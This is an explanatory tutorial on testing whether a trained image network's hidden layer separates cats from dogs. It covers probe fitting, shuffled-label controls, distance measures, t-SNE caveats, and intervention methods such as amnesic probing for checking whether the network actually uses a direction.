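Suppose someone claims that a hidden layer of 512 units separates cats from dogs in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The test set has 1,000 images of each animal that the network never trained on. It is reasonable to use 1,000 of these 2,000 images to fit a probe, 400 to choose its settings and 600 to test it, with equal numbers of cats and dogs in each part. The training images would work less well, because training has already fitted the network to their labels.

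The probe needs weight decay because a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can fit about 79% of all possible labellings of 1,000 points without error, provided the points have no special alignment. Perfect accuracy on the images used to fit the probe would mean little. On the 600 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The next step is to compute two distance measures on held-out images: nearest-neighbour accuracy and, for cats and dogs alone, the silhouette score. The same probe and distance measures should then be run on a network of the same design, preferably with several sets of random weights. A probe on the raw pixels is another useful baseline.

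Shuffled labels provide two further controls. Shuffling the cat and dog labels among all 2,000 images before fitting the probe should give a test accuracy between about 46% and 54%. A clearly higher figure suggests that test images leaked into the fitting, or that someone picked the best of many runs. This control doesn't catch near-duplicate photographs, because shuffling gives the copies unrelated labels. The second control is to train a new network on shuffled labels and fit a probe to it with the true ones. If this probe does as well as the one fitted to the original network, the correct labels weren't needed to produce the separation.

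If these checks find no leak, the main patterns are:

| Probe accuracy | Distance measures | Untrained network's probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High silhouette | Much lower | Training made the classes separable and clustered |
| High | Silhouette near zero | Much lower | Training made them separable, but images vary more in other ways |
| High | Any | Almost as high | Most of the separation comes from the pixels and the network's design |
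| Near 50% | Neighbours mostly correct | Any | The classes form local groups that a flat boundary can't separate, or the probe's fitting failed |
| Near 50% | Neighbours near 50%, silhouette near zero | Any | No separation found, though a more flexible probe might find some |

If the untrained network scores higher than the trained one, training has made the animals harder to tell apart in that layer. This could happen if both share the training label "pet".

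A t-SNE plot is worth making only after these measurements. It should show the held-out images coloured by true class, with the perplexity and starting positions reported. If the plot shows two groups and the measurements agree, it is a fair illustration. If the colours mix but the probe is accurate, the classes are still linearly separable. If the colours separate but the probe fails, nearest-neighbour accuracy in the layer can show whether the groups are real.

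### Separation that the network doesn't use

None of these results would show that the network uses the separation to tell cats from dogs. The probe, the distances and the plot depend only on the activations up to the chosen layer, so replacing all the later layers with random ones would ruin the network's predictions but leave every measurement unchanged. For example, if one unit is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs but every later weight on it is zero, a probe would score 100% using that unit even though it has no effect on the output.

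Trained networks contain information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. In one of the networks, a probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the full training set, starting from random word vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

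To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a representation and measures the effect on the main task. For a probe that separates cats from dogs along a direction $w$, the simplest version is

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

This sets every image's component along $w$ to zero. The later layers then run on $h'$. If many more predictions switch between cat and dog than after removing a random direction, that is evidence that the network uses $w$. Removing a direction can produce activations that don't normally occur in the network, so some of the changes may be side effects. If few predictions change, the network may encode the same information in another direction.

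*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how much the choice of features matters. It reports how often the output of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct flipped after groups of features were removed. Removing features important to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%.

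The way a probe is fitted can worsen this mismatch. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that, in a finite sample, even an unused direction has a small covariance with the probe's target by chance. In ordinary linear regression, the weight on a principal direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A useful direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while an unused one with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing, and a constant of 0.1 changes these weights to about 0.45 and 0.01. The paper recommends choosing the constant based on how well interventions along the probe's direction work rather than the probe's accuracy.

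The penultimate layer is easier to check because we know the final classifier's weights. The network's choice between cat and dog depends on the direction $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$ and the difference between the two biases. If a probe separates the animals equally well along a very different direction, the layer contains a separation that the final classifier makes little use of.
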